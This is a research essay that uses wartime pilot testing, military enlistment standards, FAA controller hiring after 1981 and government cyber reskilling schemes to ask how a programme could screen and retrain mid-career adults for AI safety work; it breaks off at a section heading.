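In June 1943 the psychologists avoided the problem of range restriction by sending 1,143 men to flight training regardless of their test scores, including the 42% who had failed the qualifying examination. The men had all volunteered and passed the medical checks, so they were not a cross-section of the population.

Of the 1,143 men, 265 (23%) graduated as pilots. Another 187 left for medical or administrative reasons, such as a fear of flying. Excluding them, about 72% failed. (Damos gives 700 failures among the remaining 956 men, but the other figures give 691.) The composite pilot score had a validity of 0.66 for passing the whole course. The qualifying examination alone had a validity of 0.46, but that figure covers only the stages up to the end of elementary training.

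Both are biserial correlations, which assume that flying skill follows a bell curve and that trainees above a cutoff pass while the rest fail. An ordinary correlation between the composite score and the pass-or-fail result would be about 0.48. The biserial figure is the right one to use in Taylor and Russell's method of estimating success rates. The table below applies that method to a programme in which 23% of all applicants could graduate, as in the 1943 group.

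| Who enters training | Share who graduate | Applicants tested per 100 graduates | Trainees per 100 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 430 | 430 |
| Top half by score | 40% | 510 | 250 |
| Top fifth | 59% | 850 | 170 |
| Top twentieth | 79% | 2,550 | 130 |

By the same calculation, the lower-scoring half would have supplied only about 38 of the 265 graduates. Thorndike put the cost of training a pilot at $25,000, so a day and a half of testing easily paid for itself. Most of the saving comes from excluding the lower half. Admitting only the top twentieth instead of the top fifth saves about 40 training places per 100 graduates, but requires 1,700 more applicants.

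A validity of 0.66 is about twice the revised estimate of 0.31 for general ability tests in ordinary jobs. Part of the difference is due to the absence of range restriction. The Army also predicted success in training rather than supervisors' ratings, and it used a battery built for one job. An organiser screening thousands of adults cheaply would have a test closer to the qualifying examination, whose first version had a validity of only 0.20 against results from advanced training. The 0.46 came from a version the psychologists rewrote over the following year to concentrate on pilots.

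The individual tests also differed in what they measured. These are some of their validities in the unselected group, which Damos takes from the official overview, Flanagan's *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (1948):

| Test | Validity |
|---|---|
| General information | 0.51 |
| Reading aircraft instruments | 0.48 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.43 |
| Reaction time with a choice of responses | 0.42 |
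| Complex coordination | 0.41 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.33 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 |

The psychologists used general information tests partly to measure motivation, on the theory that a man who cares about flying picks up facts about it. These tests were the best predictor, which is awkward for a scheme aimed at people who have never considered AI safety, since they have had no reason to learn about it. The psychologists also tried interviews, direct observation of candidates at work and 11 personality inventories. The two best-known inventories were of no use, and neither interviews nor observation predicted results well enough to be kept.

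In the Navy, how well a test predicted success depended on the part of training being predicted. Among 2,356 students, a 12-minute intelligence test had a validity of 0.31 for classroom-based ground school but only 0.12 for flying. A biographical questionnaire had a validity of 0.06 for ground school and 0.29 for flying. The 0.29 may be too high, because from 1942 the Navy consulted the questionnaire score when deciding whether to keep students who were doing badly, so a low score could cause the failure it was supposed to predict. The Navy had already rejected some applicants, which would have lowered all four figures.

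### What the same scores predicted twelve years later

After the war the Army still had the scores on punch cards, and Thorndike used them to test whether aptitude tests predict careers. He began with a trial sample of 1,500 men who had taken the battery in 1943. His team found out what more than 1,000 of them were doing ten years later, and the results looked promising. Among 27 accountants who reported their income, the better-paid had clearly higher scores in arithmetic reasoning. Mathematics scores predicted who became an engineer but did little to predict which of the 54 engineers earned most. The best predictor of engineers' incomes was a test of matching aerial photographs to maps.

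Thorndike warned his audience that he had picked the most striking charts. Some other results made no sense, such as the finding that successful insurance salesmen excelled only in motor coordination. He then drew a sample of 17,000 from the 75,000 men who took one version of the battery between July and December 1943. He and Elizabeth Hagen published the results in 1959 as *Ten Thousand Careers*.

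According to McClelland (1973), in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, Thorndike and Hagen calculated about 12,000 correlations between test scores and measures of success within occupations, and found no more significant ones than chance would produce. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance would produce about 600. McClelland, a Harvard psychologist and critic of ability testing, concluded that the tests were invalid. He mentions that finger dexterity was negatively related to dentists' incomes.

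That conclusion goes too far. All these men had passed the qualifying examination, and each occupation then narrowed the range of ability further, so correlations within an occupation were bound to be low. The study also used crude measures of success, such as income, how much a man liked his job and how good he thought he was at it. Many accountants of equal skill earn different amounts because they live in different cities or work for different firms.

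Taubman and Wales (1974), in *The NBER-TH Sample*, summarise the 1959 findings less drastically, saying that ability had very little to do with earnings within a narrow occupation but that average ability differed considerably between occupations. They used a 1969 survey of the same men, then about 47, which produced 4,443 usable replies. In a second chapter, *Earnings* (1974), they divided the men into fifths by mathematical ability. Among men with only a high school diploma, the gap in earnings between the top and bottom fifths was 17% of the average in 1955 and 25% in 1969. Mathematical ability also mattered within the broad groups of managers, professionals, technical workers and salesmen, but not among clerical and manual workers. Physical coordination and spatial perception, which helped to predict who could learn to fly, had no significant effect on earnings.

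Even so, education, tested ability, family background, health and age together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the men's earnings. Ability also took time to affect pay. It made no difference to starting salaries, except among men with graduate training.

The same battery, given to the same kind of men, was good at predicting who would pass flying school but hardly predicted success within a later occupation, which is disappointing for AI safety. A battery built for AI research might do better, since pilots' tests were never designed to find good accountants. But the trial sample shows why the results of such a battery would need careful judgement. With 27 accountants and 16 tests, a few impressive charts will appear by luck.

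### What happened when the armed forces lowered their standards

Besides the small, deliberate experiment of 1943, the US armed forces have admitted hundreds of thousands of recruits with low test scores, once as a policy and once by mistake.

The policy, Project 100,000, began in October 1966. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) called the recruits "New Standards" men because they would not have qualified under the old rules. Dawson's *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (1994) explains that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara required every service to take a set percentage of its recruits from "Mental Group IV". This group covers roughly the 10th to the 30th percentile of the enlistment test. The policy was less unusual than its reputation suggests, because the armed forces admitted more low-scoring men during the Second World War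 and the Korean War, both in numbers and as a share of all personnel (Warne, 2026).

Many of these men did their jobs adequately. Researchers at HumRRO, which studied military training, compared men of different aptitude after different lengths of time in the job. McFann's *HumRRO Research and Project 100,000* reports evidence that many men labelled low-aptitude perform effectively. This fits the finding that ability tests predict performance less well in simple jobs than in complex ones. These results are therefore poor evidence that low scorers could learn AI research, but they do show that a cutoff turns away people who would have been good enough.

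The project's supporters also hoped that military training would help these men in civilian life. Laurence and Ramsberger, who wrote a book on the project and the later scoring mistake, found no evidence that it did. Many of the veterans were worse off, economically and socially, than comparable men who had never served. Training for a job inside a large organisation may be of little use to the next employer.

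The mistake began in January 1976, when all the services adopted a new version of the enlistment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The test's developers made an error in converting the number of correct answers into a percentile of the reference population. At CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy and Marine Corps, an analyst named Sims found that scores were 15 to 17 percentage points too high. By the time follow-up studies confirmed this, the services had taken in about 360,000 people who should have been ineligible, according to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*. A corrected version came into use in October 1980, and Congress later capped Category IV, the lowest group that the services accept, at 20% of recruits (CNA).

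A wrong conversion table changes candidates' percentiles but not their order. It harms an employer that uses a fixed pass mark, as the armed forces did, but would not affect a scheme that takes the best 100 of 1,000 applicants. Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants. This is a more serious problem for a competitive scheme, because coaching moves some people ahead of others who are just as able.

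### Tests for radio technicians and cyber specialists

The wartime Navy also needed people to maintain radio and radar sets, work that was closer to AI evaluation in its intellectual demands than flying was. It offered a ten-month course in advanced electronics and chose students with a short exam called the Eddy Test. A student newspaper notice, *Navy V-6 Plan Offers Radar, Radio Training* (1944), invited men of 17 or over who knew some mathematics and physics and a little about radio. *Radio News* (1945) described the test as a way to pick those most likely to complete the course.

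The Navy looked for people who already had some background, and it could offer them an unusually strong inducement: it guaranteed naval service to men who were under draft age or waiting for induction if they passed. During a war with conscription, that was a good reason to take a difficult test and then persist with ten months of electronics. An AI safety programme, by contrast, has to persuade people such as a 40-year-old engineer to give up a salary.

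The armed forces now face a similar task with cyber security. An expert panel recommended adding a test of computing knowledge to the enlistment battery, and the Air Force led its development from 2008. The Cyber Test measures what recruits already know about computers and networks. It measures ability only indirectly, on the assumption that young people who are interested in computers and learn quickly will have picked up more. The wartime general information test worked similarly. Cyber Test scores predict final grades in technical training, and they add about as much to the general battery as its older technical subtests do.

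A small Swedish trial suggests how large the improvement might be. Sixty-two conscripts took a purpose-built cyber test, and 27 of those selected finished a year of training. After a correction for range restriction, the ordinary enlistment test accounted for 20% of the variation in their course scores, and the two tests together accounted for 34%. Validity therefore rose from about 0.45 to 0.58. With only 27 people, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

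In the US Air Force's course for cyber operators, students found the blocks on the Windows and Linux operating systems hardest and were most likely to wash out there, according to *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard*. Recruits with higher scores on the battery's electrical composite, which combines mathematics, science and electronics, got better grades in those blocks. This suggests that a retraining scheme should teach the prerequisite that causes the most failures before the expensive part of the course begins. Applicants who cannot get through a few weeks of Linux at home would learn before then that they may struggle.

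Attention control, the ability to keep to a task and ignore distractions, may be worth testing alongside general ability and technical knowledge. Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) tested it in military students. Among student air traffic controllers, it explained 9.1% of the variation in academic performance beyond what the other measures explained, compared with 5.2% for the standard enlistment score. But it added little for student naval aviators, so the result may depend on the job.

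### Rebuilding air traffic control after 1981

In August 1981 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and the government fired more than 11,000 of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, lost most of its controllers and had to replace them quickly from the general population, mostly with people who had never done the work. That makes it the closest case to the proposal for AI safety.

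The FAA selected controllers in two stages. Applicants first took an aptitude test based on controllers' tasks, and could earn extra points on a test of their knowledge of air traffic control. Between 1981 and 1992 more than 400,000 people took the tests, and the FAA hired roughly a tenth of them, choosing from the highest scorers. The second stage was a course at the FAA's academy. Recruits who failed it lost the chance to become controllers, and those who passed continued training under qualified controllers at a control tower or radar centre. Pass rates at the academy were higher than under the previous selection method at every level of score.

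The FAA recruited quickly, hiring and giving basic training to more than 8,000 people in about the first two years. It had 16,200 controllers before the strike but thought it needed fewer, so it aimed for about 12,500. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it reached that number by September 1985, just over four years after the dismissals.

The total was misleading because many of the 12,500 could not yet do the whole job. A controller becomes fully qualified only after learning every position in an area of airspace. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that in 1986 only 66% of controllers had done so, against a target of 75%, and that more trainees were dropping out than before the strike. GAO criticised the FAA for counting trainees and fully qualified controllers together when it reported its progress. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1987) found that in May 1987 there were still fewer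 fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

By July 1987 the FAA had reached Congress's new target of 15,000 controllers. But GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that some facilities could not provide enough staff cover or qualified instructors. More testing could not fix this, because each trainee needed the attention of a qualified controller, and qualified controllers were in the shortest supply.

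Ten years after the strike, the FAA was about 700 controllers short of a goal of 18,300, or 4%, and some of the busiest facilities were much further behind (GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991)). Large-scale hiring ended in mid-1992. The rebuilding therefore took four years by the most generous measure and about ten by a stricter one. Growing air traffic caused part of the delay because it kept raising the staffing goal.

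The FAA has decades of practice, a standard test and its own academy, but it still has trouble turning applicants into controllers. A recent GAO review found that the FAA had about 200,000 applicants over the last several years, yet the number of controllers fell by about 6% in a decade while flights increased by 10%. One cause of the decline was government shutdowns, which interrupted training. GAO also found that the FAA does not consistently use its hiring and training data to identify the steps at which it loses good candidates.

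### What these employers had that AI safety research lacks

Flying schools taught the same manoeuvres to thousands of students, and instructors could tell within months who had learned them. This gave the psychologists a clear measure of success and enough results to discard the tests that didn't predict it. AI evaluation has some tasks that can be taught and judged this way, such as finding out why an automated test of a model gives the wrong score. Alignment research has few, because its projects differ and it may take a year to recognise a good result. Even MATS, with about 120 fellows in a cohort, would need roughly ten cohorts to match the size of the 1943 group.

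The armed forces could also keep the people they trained. A recruit who finishes a long technical course normally owes the service several years of work, so the service has time to recover the cost of training. An adult who has just learned to evaluate language models can leave immediately for a better-paid job building them. A charity could ask trainees to repay their stipends if they left the field, but that would probably discourage the mid-career applicants it wants most.

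Both the armed forces and the FAA ran their own schools, so they could change the course when students failed and add places when they needed more staff. They also had jobs for everyone who finished, so they could accept losing many trainees along the way. The FAA had thousands of vacancies and hired its trainees before sending them to the academy, and the wartime Army had more planes than pilots. Most technical organisations in AI safety are too small to promise a job to someone who has not yet started training.

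## What happened when governments retrained workers for cyber security?

The US and British governments have both tried to fill cyber security jobs by testing working adults for aptitude and giving the best of them a few months of training. Both had far more applicants than places. Most trainees passed their exams, but a much smaller number found jobs in the field. Unlike the wartime Army and the FAA, these programs did not have a job ready for each person they trained.

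| Course | Applicants | Trainees | Finished | In cyber jobs | Who counted the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US academy, first cohort, 2019 | over 1,500 | 30 | about 30 | none after six months | trade press |
| US academy, second cohort, 2019 | 600 | 20 | 19 | about 4 | the training contractor |
| UK Upskill in Cyber, 2022 | 1,876 | 217 | 149 after four months | 39 after four months | independent evaluators |

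### The Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy

The Trump administration launched the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy in November 2018 to turn civil servants with no IT background into cyber defence analysts, who search network data for signs of an attack and help to deal with it. The academy planned 25 places for the first cohort, then added an online option because most of those chosen lived outside Washington. GovLoop puts the final intake at 30, about 2% of applicants. Margaret Weichert, a senior official at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said the academy had no room for about 300 more people who had the aptitude and the desire. Her total of 2,300 applications, reported in Nextgov's *OMB Official* (2019), is higher than any other source's and may include the second cohort.

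SANS, a company that sells cyber security training, taught the three-month course. The course prepared trainees for two exams, in security essentials and incident handling, run by GIAC, an exam body that SANS founded. SANS reported that 97% of trainees passed the essentials exam on their first attempt and 91% passed the incident handling exam on theirs, with average scores above the industry's. SANS had an interest in good results, but working professionals take the same exams. The results are reasonable evidence that strictly selected beginners can learn entry-level material in three months, though they don't show how well a graduate would handle a real attack.

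The second cohort was also open to people who already worked in IT. Comtech, a telecommunications company, chose 20 of the 600 applicants with a questionnaire covering 44 characteristics. FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy's second cohort moves on, trainers reflect* explains that some questions were basic science and mathematics problems, while others asked about career interests, tolerance for repetitive tasks and whether the applicant liked working alone. Comtech gave extra weight to accuracy, but not to perfectionism that stops people finishing an assignment.

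During the eight weeks of teaching, trainees took five weekly practical tests in a simulated network, each on a different part of an analyst's job. In one, they were told that a hacker had broken in and had to work out what had happened, when, and which piece of data the hacker had used. An AI evaluator does similar work when reading the log of a failed run. Comtech reported that 16 of the 19 people who finished had moved up at least one level of experience on its own scale. But Comtech had also selected the trainees, trained them and scored their progress. It published no comparison of selection scores with later results, and 19 people would have been too few for a useful one.

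### How many graduates moved into cyber jobs

The figures on how many graduates found new jobs conflict. Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice to Fix Reskilling Program* (2020) reports that the programme had led to no transfers to new jobs. The article draws on *Issues of Merit* (2020), a newsletter from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which studies the federal personnel system. But the newsletter gives no number and says only that the volunteers found they qualified for entry-level posts at much lower pay. Comtech said that 20% of its graduates had won cyber positions, which would be about four of the 19.

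Both could be right, because Government Executive was writing mainly about the first cohort and Comtech about the second, which included IT staff who had less to learn. In an interview with C4ISRNET after the second cohort graduated, Jason Gray, one of the two officials in charge, said that two employees were going through background checks for related jobs and a third was on a temporary assignment. Roughly one in ten of the 49 or so graduates therefore moved into cyber security, which is four people if Comtech's four include those two, or about six if they don't and both got their jobs.

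Gray's colleague Dorothy Aronson said, "At the end, could they get hired? No." She still considered the academy a success because it had shown that talented people wanted the training and could absorb it quickly. Its organisers had never promised jobs, and Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer who led it, said they had not been trying to match trainees to particular openings. The academy chose and trained people before looking for jobs for them, which was probably the main flaw in its design.

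### Whether pay grades and hiring rules were to blame

Most federal civil servants have a grade on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15 and ties pay to the job. The first cohort came from grades 12 to 15, the top of the scale, while posts for new cyber defence analysts were usually lower. According to FCW's *Lessons of the Cyber Reskilling Academy* (2021), graduates generally needed a year of experience in the field to enter a post at their own grade. To get that experience, they had to take a junior job and a pay cut.

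Mary Gabriel, who bought ships for the Coast Guard, passed the course but told reporters she could find no analyst post at her grade (Nextgov, *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills*, 2019). Finding a post was also harder because most federal cyber jobs were in Washington. Weichert complained that, under the rules, a junior employee at GS-5 who learned the skills could reach GS-9 only by leaving the government and coming back, by which time the skills might be out of date.

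James Read, the Merit Systems Protection Board's policy director, explained that an exception would be difficult because federal law requires equal pay for substantially equal work. A retrained manager therefore cannot earn a manager's salary for doing the same job as a beginner. The government protects people's pay for a time if it abolishes their posts, but not if they choose to move. Read said the armed forces and the Foreign Service differ because rank belongs to the person rather than the job. An officer who moves to a new specialty normally keeps the same pay, which gives military retraining an advantage unrelated to tests or teaching.

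Weichert insisted that the graduates were qualified and that only the system stood in their way. Bill Hunt, chief enterprise architect at the Small Business Administration, objected in WorkScoop's *‘Rigid’ pay system blamed for Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy struggles* that nobody can learn cyber security in six weeks. The course was longer than that, but he had a point. A rule requiring a year of experience is crude, but few employers would put someone with three months of training in a senior security post. A record of how the graduates performed on the job would help settle the argument, but none seems to exist.

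The government's first remedy was to offer graduates temporary assignments, or "details", of about nine months in other agencies. These would have supplied most of the missing experience, but they depended on managers being willing to lend their staff. That proved hard in a later programme, which Congress set up so that people already in cyber jobs could work for a time at another agency. Only eight people completed a rotation, MeriTalk reports from a July 2026 GAO review. Two of the reasons, according to HSToday's *GAO*, were too few eligible applicants and too little support from managers at the employees' home agencies. The government has effectively halted the programme.

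Aronson drew a different lesson from the academy, that gradual changes within an occupation might work better than complete retraining. She pointed to a six-month data analysis course that began at the Census Bureau. A statistician who learns new methods keeps the same job, grade and manager. Some academy graduates benefited in this way. Gabriel could ask better questions about the security requirements for new ships, and a privacy officer at the Department of Education understood what the security team could find out after a data breach.

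### The academy at CISA

The CIO Council, the committee of chief information officers that ran the academy, said it would evaluate the first two cohorts before deciding what to do next. It did not announce a third. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs a similar programme, the Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy, for full-time federal employees of any grade. Its main courses run online for four to 12 weeks during working hours, and employees' agencies continue to pay their salaries.

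CISA appears to have given up competitive screening. Applicants send in a form signed by a supervisor, and the instructions in CISA's *Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy Pathways* mention no aptitude test. By spring 2026, CISA closed applications for a course once 30 people had applied, which left little room to choose among them. CISA instead suggests what people should already know. The 12-week course in defensive security is open to beginners, but CISA does not recommend its four-week machine learning course to them because the material moves quickly from the basics to neural networks and generative models.

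The academy also does not repeat the promise that embarrassed its predecessor. Graduates get basic skills and a voucher for a certification exam, but CISA's *Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy FAQs* warns that they may not get a cyber job or a higher pay grade. CISA's public descriptions of the programme give no figures for how many graduates have changed jobs, so it is impossible to tell whether it is any better than its predecessor at placing people.

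The academy's funding has been uncertain. Defense One (2025) reported a proposed cut of $45 million to CISA's cyber education and training, while the agency expected to lose about 1,300 staff. The academy survived, and CISA's *Cyber Training Updates* (2026) lists four courses starting between May and July 2026. But CISA had originally scheduled the year's first courses in incident response and defensive security for October and January, and the bulletin now lists them for May and June, so the earlier sessions probably never ran. Even the full timetable of 12 courses would train only about 360 people a year.

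### Earlier British schemes

SANS had already tried this approach in Britain. About 25,000 people took the test for some 30 places at an academy it ran in 2015. The Cyber Retraining Academy followed in 2017 with about 55 trainees, and the government set up a separate academy for its civil servants.

The 2015 figures show how much interest a free online test can attract, but they are a poor guide to what a larger scheme could achieve. If test scores follow a bell curve, the top 30 of 25,000 people average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for the top 5%. A course that works for those 30 may not work for the thousand people ranked just below them.

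QA, another training company, took the opposite approach in its programme for the British government, offering 200 places with "no barriers to entry". It had 12 weeks to recruit the learners, teach them and evaluate its own programme, which was too short to see whether anyone had changed career.

### Who got into Upskill in Cyber

In 2022 the British government paid SANS to run a larger pilot, Upskill in Cyber, and hired the research firms Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics to evaluate it. Their *Upskill in Cyber Pilot Evaluation* (2023) follows the applicants from the first advertisement to their early job searches.

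The free scheme took applications for only four weeks but attracted 1,876 people, nearly twice the target. Their average age was 36. Two-thirds had jobs, and among those the most common fields were IT and healthcare, with 12% each, followed by retail and education. The organisers of a screening scheme for AI safety would hope to reach roughly this population.

Applicants took a two-hour online test with 50 questions, half on aptitude and half on existing skills. SANS accepted people who scored above 64 out of 100 on both the aptitude section and the whole test. It rejected those below 56 on aptitude and 50 overall, and considered the others individually, taking account of motivation and experience. It judged 581 applicants suitable and offered places to 223, of whom 217 took part. Of the rejected applicants, 78% were turned down for low scores and 20%, about 330 people, because the course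 was full.

Those accepted had an average score of 66, compared with 39 for everyone else, but that difference shows only that SANS followed its own rule. The evaluators don't report whether trainees with higher scores did better in the exams or found jobs more easily, which they would need to know to judge whether the test worked. They rely instead on interviews in which trainees called the test difficult but suitable. Some trainees thought a background in science or computing had helped them, which is plausible because half the test was about existing skills. One employer complained that the test ruled out good candidates with other strengths, and another wanted SANS to test attitude as well.

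SANS accepted 158 of 828 white applicants (19%) but only 59 of 1,048 from ethnic minorities (6%). The evaluation gives these counts but not the acceptance rates. With a single cutoff score, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the groups' average scores would produce this difference. That is close to the gap between white and Black Americans on ability tests. The groups may have differed in education or experience, and the evaluation does not include scores by ethnicity. Still, SANS selected mainly by score, so the test probably explains much of the difference. Acceptance rates for men and women were similar, at 12% and 10%.

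### What the trainees had achieved by November 2022

The programme consisted of two SANS courses, one on the foundations of computing and security and one on security essentials. It was meant to take ten weeks from 4 July, and most people studied at their own pace around jobs and families. By 14 November, when the evaluators stopped collecting data, 149 of the 217 trainees (69%) had completed both courses. Another 40 had passed the first exam and were waiting to take the second, and 26 had withdrawn or paused. Trainees mainly complained of too little time for the second course, which three-quarters of survey respondents found difficult.

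At that point 39 trainees had cyber security jobs, which was 18% of everyone who started, or 26% of the number who had finished. The total was certain to rise because many were still studying. Another 58 were waiting to hear about interviews. If all of them had succeeded, 45% of everyone who started would have had jobs.

The evaluators could not tell how many of the 39 would have found such jobs without the programme. Eight of the 39 rated its contribution at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the sample is small and it is hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. Some trainees said they would have looked for another course or taken a computing degree, so the programme may have brought forward a move they would have made anyway.

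The evaluators also relied on trainees' ratings of themselves before and after the training, with no independent test of skills. They matched the two sets of answers for 103 people, and the proportion who considered their cyber security knowledge and skills advanced rose from 12% to 73%. The trainees had studied foundations and essentials part-time for a few months, so the rise probably reflects confidence more than expertise.

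Employers liked the scheme but were slow to hire from it. The evaluators interviewed five who had helped with mentoring or the careers fair, and none had yet recruited a trainee. Several trainees seemed to know only about the most common entry-level job, monitoring alerts in a security operations centre. The evaluation recommends more help for employers who want to create entry-level jobs, which suggests that a shortage of cyber security staff does not automatically lead employers to hire beginners.

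Career changers had particular trouble. Some were reluctant to give up an established salary for an entry-level one, and planned further training in the hope of starting at a higher level. Others did not know which of their skills would be useful. The sessions on CVs and interviews were aimed at people with less experience and did little to help career changers. One trainee with a degree in creative writing found a better route when advisers explained that security firms badly needed people to write training materials.

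### Could anyone measure the programme's effect?

An annex to the evaluation considers how a second phase could compare trainees with similar people who did not get in. It rules out a randomised trial because SANS chose people by test score. But SANS had 581 suitable applicants for its 223 offers and could have drawn lots among them. If researchers had then traced everyone, and about a fifth had found cyber jobs, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between applicants who were offered places and those who were not.

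The evaluators' first choice was a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff. An applicant who scores 65 is much like one who scores 63, but only the first gets a place. If a later outcome jumps suddenly at the cutoff when plotted against the test score, the programme is the likely cause, since the two groups were almost the same to begin with. The "maybe" category makes the cutoff less sharp, so the analysis would have to allow for the chance of admission rising gradually with the score.

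The bigger problem was the small sample. Only 93 of the 1,659 unsuccessful applicants (6%) had answered the follow-up survey, and most of them had scored far from the cutoff. For the second phase alone, the evaluators expected to have data on about 45 trainees and 14 rejected applicants within 12 points of the cutoff. They would need 108 rejected applicants to detect a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation. Combining both phases would reduce the requirement to 48. They expected only 21, but thought 48 was possible if more people replied. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would require 1,232, several times the number of rejected applicants who scored that close to the cutoff.

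Their second choice was to use all the survey responses, giving more weight to rejected applicants who resembled the trainees in age, education, employment and other recorded characteristics. This makes better use of a small sample, but it cannot adjust for anything the survey didn't measure, such as determination.

Neither method would have measured the most important outcome, which is whether trainees worked in cyber security a year later. The annex instead proposes measuring trainees' own ratings of their knowledge, interest and confidence. The main report does recommend a follow-up survey after six to 12 months, which could at least have shown how many trainees had cyber security jobs.

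### Results from later cohorts

The second phase began in 2023 and lasted 14 weeks instead of 10, according to a SANS press release. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of it. The government's page for the pilot, DSIT's *Upskill in Cyber pilot evaluation* (2023), says the research ended in November 2022, before this phase began.

SANS, which provided the training, claims in a brochure advertising its programmes that 73% of students from the 2023 programme "are now Employed in a Cyber Role". The independent evaluation found 18%, but the two figures are hard to compare. The evaluators counted everyone who had started, at a time when many were still taking exams. SANS may have counted a year or more later, which could explain much of the difference. But SANS does not state in the brochure whether the 73% refers to everyone who enrolled or only to those who finished or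 replied to a survey. The figure may also include people who already had a technical job with some security work.

SANS's figures are more reliable for certificates than for jobs. Its *Upskill in Cyber UK* states that 69% of the 2022 trainees had earned two certificates, the same share that the evaluators found. Anyone can check exam records, but a "cyber role" is easier to define generously, and the number of people in one depends heavily on when they are counted.

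### Why career changers faced a pay cut in both countries

British employers have no General Schedule, and most can pay recruits whatever they like, but career changers on Upskill in Cyber had the same difficulty as American civil servants at GS-12 and above. After a few months of training, both groups were beginners in a new field, and employers pay beginners less than experienced staff. The federal rules made this problem worse for the civil servants by blocking exceptions, but did not cause it.

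A longer course would help only partly, since people learn much of what employers want on the job. Finding the employer first, as the FAA did, would be better because trainees would earn a salary while they learn. AI evaluation organisations could do something similar on a small scale by agreeing, before a course begins, to take on a fixed number of people, and a funder could pay part of their first-year salaries.

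The choice of trainees matters too. A mid-career accountant who becomes a junior AI evaluator gives up most of the value of 15 years' experience, while a security tester or software auditor who learns to evaluate language models gives up much less and may be able to start doing evaluations in their current job. Testing everyone and taking the highest scorers would not account for this difference, and could fill a scheme with able people who cannot afford to take the jobs it leads to.

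## Do programmes create specialists or pick people who would have succeeded anyway?

The evaluators of Upskill in Cyber could not tell how many of the trainees who got cyber security jobs would have found one anyway. The same question is unanswered for AI safety fellowships. Economists have been able to answer it for some American job-training programmes because these screened applicants and then assigned places by lottery. The best of these programmes greatly increased the number of people who entered the occupation they trained for, though the jobs were very different from research.

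### What a placement rate leaves out

Fellowships usually advertise their conversion rate as a placement rate. Strict selection can produce a high placement rate without any teaching. Suppose half of a programme's applicants would find jobs in the field by themselves within two years. If the organisers accept the top 5%, and the selection scores predict who will find a job with a validity of 0.5, about 88% of the people they accept would find one even if the programme taught them nothing.

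A placement also adds nobody to the field if the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Suppose a programme places 80 of its 100 graduates. If 40 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, and employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 jobs with people just as good, the programme has added ten specialists, despite its 80% placement rate. Picking people well saves employers the work of finding them, but it does not enlarge the workforce.

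### Training places assigned by lottery

A lottery can show how many trainees would have become specialists without the training. The organisers screen applicants as usual, then offer places at random to some of those who pass. The others who passed form a control group that is, on average, just as able and motivated. Any later difference between the groups comes from the offer of training or from chance.

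The WorkAdvance trial used this method with 2,564 low-income adults, whom four American training organisations enrolled between 2011 and 2013. Each organisation taught skills for particular industries and helped people find work and advance in it. *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* (Tessler, Bangser and colleagues, 2014) reports that on average only one in five applicants was eligible and qualified. Most of the others withdrew or scored too low on tests of basic academic skills, and staff rejected relatively few on their own judgement.

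About two years after the lottery, researchers asked people in both groups about their current or most recent job. The table uses results from *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021). The percentages for the group offered training include people who never finished the course.

| Organisation and industry | Control group working in the industry | People offered training working in the industry | Earnings gain, years 2–3 |
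|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (information technology) | 18% | 60% | 31% |
| Madison Strategies (transport, manufacturing) | 21% | 44% | 6% |
| Towards Employment (health care, manufacturing) | 31% | 49% | 12% |
| St. Nick's Alliance (pest control, environmental clean-up) | 10% | 21% | −1% |
| All four | 21% | 45% | 13% |

Per Scholas, in the Bronx, had a placement rate of 60% by this measure. In the control group, 18% found work in information technology without the programme, so about 70% of Per Scholas's placements were due to the programme. Across all four organisations, the share is about half. Towards Employment had a higher placement rate than Madison Strategies but made less difference, because nearly a third of its control group found work in the same industries unaided.

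The earnings gains were statistically significant only at Per Scholas and for the four organisations combined. MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated WorkAdvance, reported that by 2017 and 2018 Per Scholas was the only one of the four with a significant effect on average earnings.

The Per Scholas effect lasted for years but may have faded. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) puts the earnings gain at 14 to 15% in years seven and eight, then at 5 to 6% in years nine and ten, when it was no longer statistically significant. Over the whole decade, people offered training earned about $42,000 more than the control group, and the programme cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 prices. An earlier trial at Per Scholas, with 443 people, found a 32% gain in the second year, but it relied on self-reported earnings. Arnold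 Ventures, a philanthropic funder, paid for the long-term follow-ups of the later trial.

Year Up produced larger effects with a longer programme. It takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time, and it accepted about one applicant in six. In 2013 and 2014 it held a lottery among 2,544 people who had passed its screening. The winners spent six months in class and six months as interns, often at large companies. At the follow-up survey, 46% of the winners were working in an occupation Year Up trained for, compared with 18% of the control group. About a year and a half after the lottery, they earned 53% more than the control group. In February 2026 Arnold Ventures reported that the earnings gain in the seventh year was 30%, or $8,251, with no sign of fading.

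Year Up cost $28,290 per person, but employers paid 59% of that in return for the interns. Of the graduates who had jobs four months after the programme, 41% were working for the company where they had interned. More than half of the control group took other training, mostly at community colleges, so Year Up did better than the courses these young people would have found for themselves.

### Why the training worked

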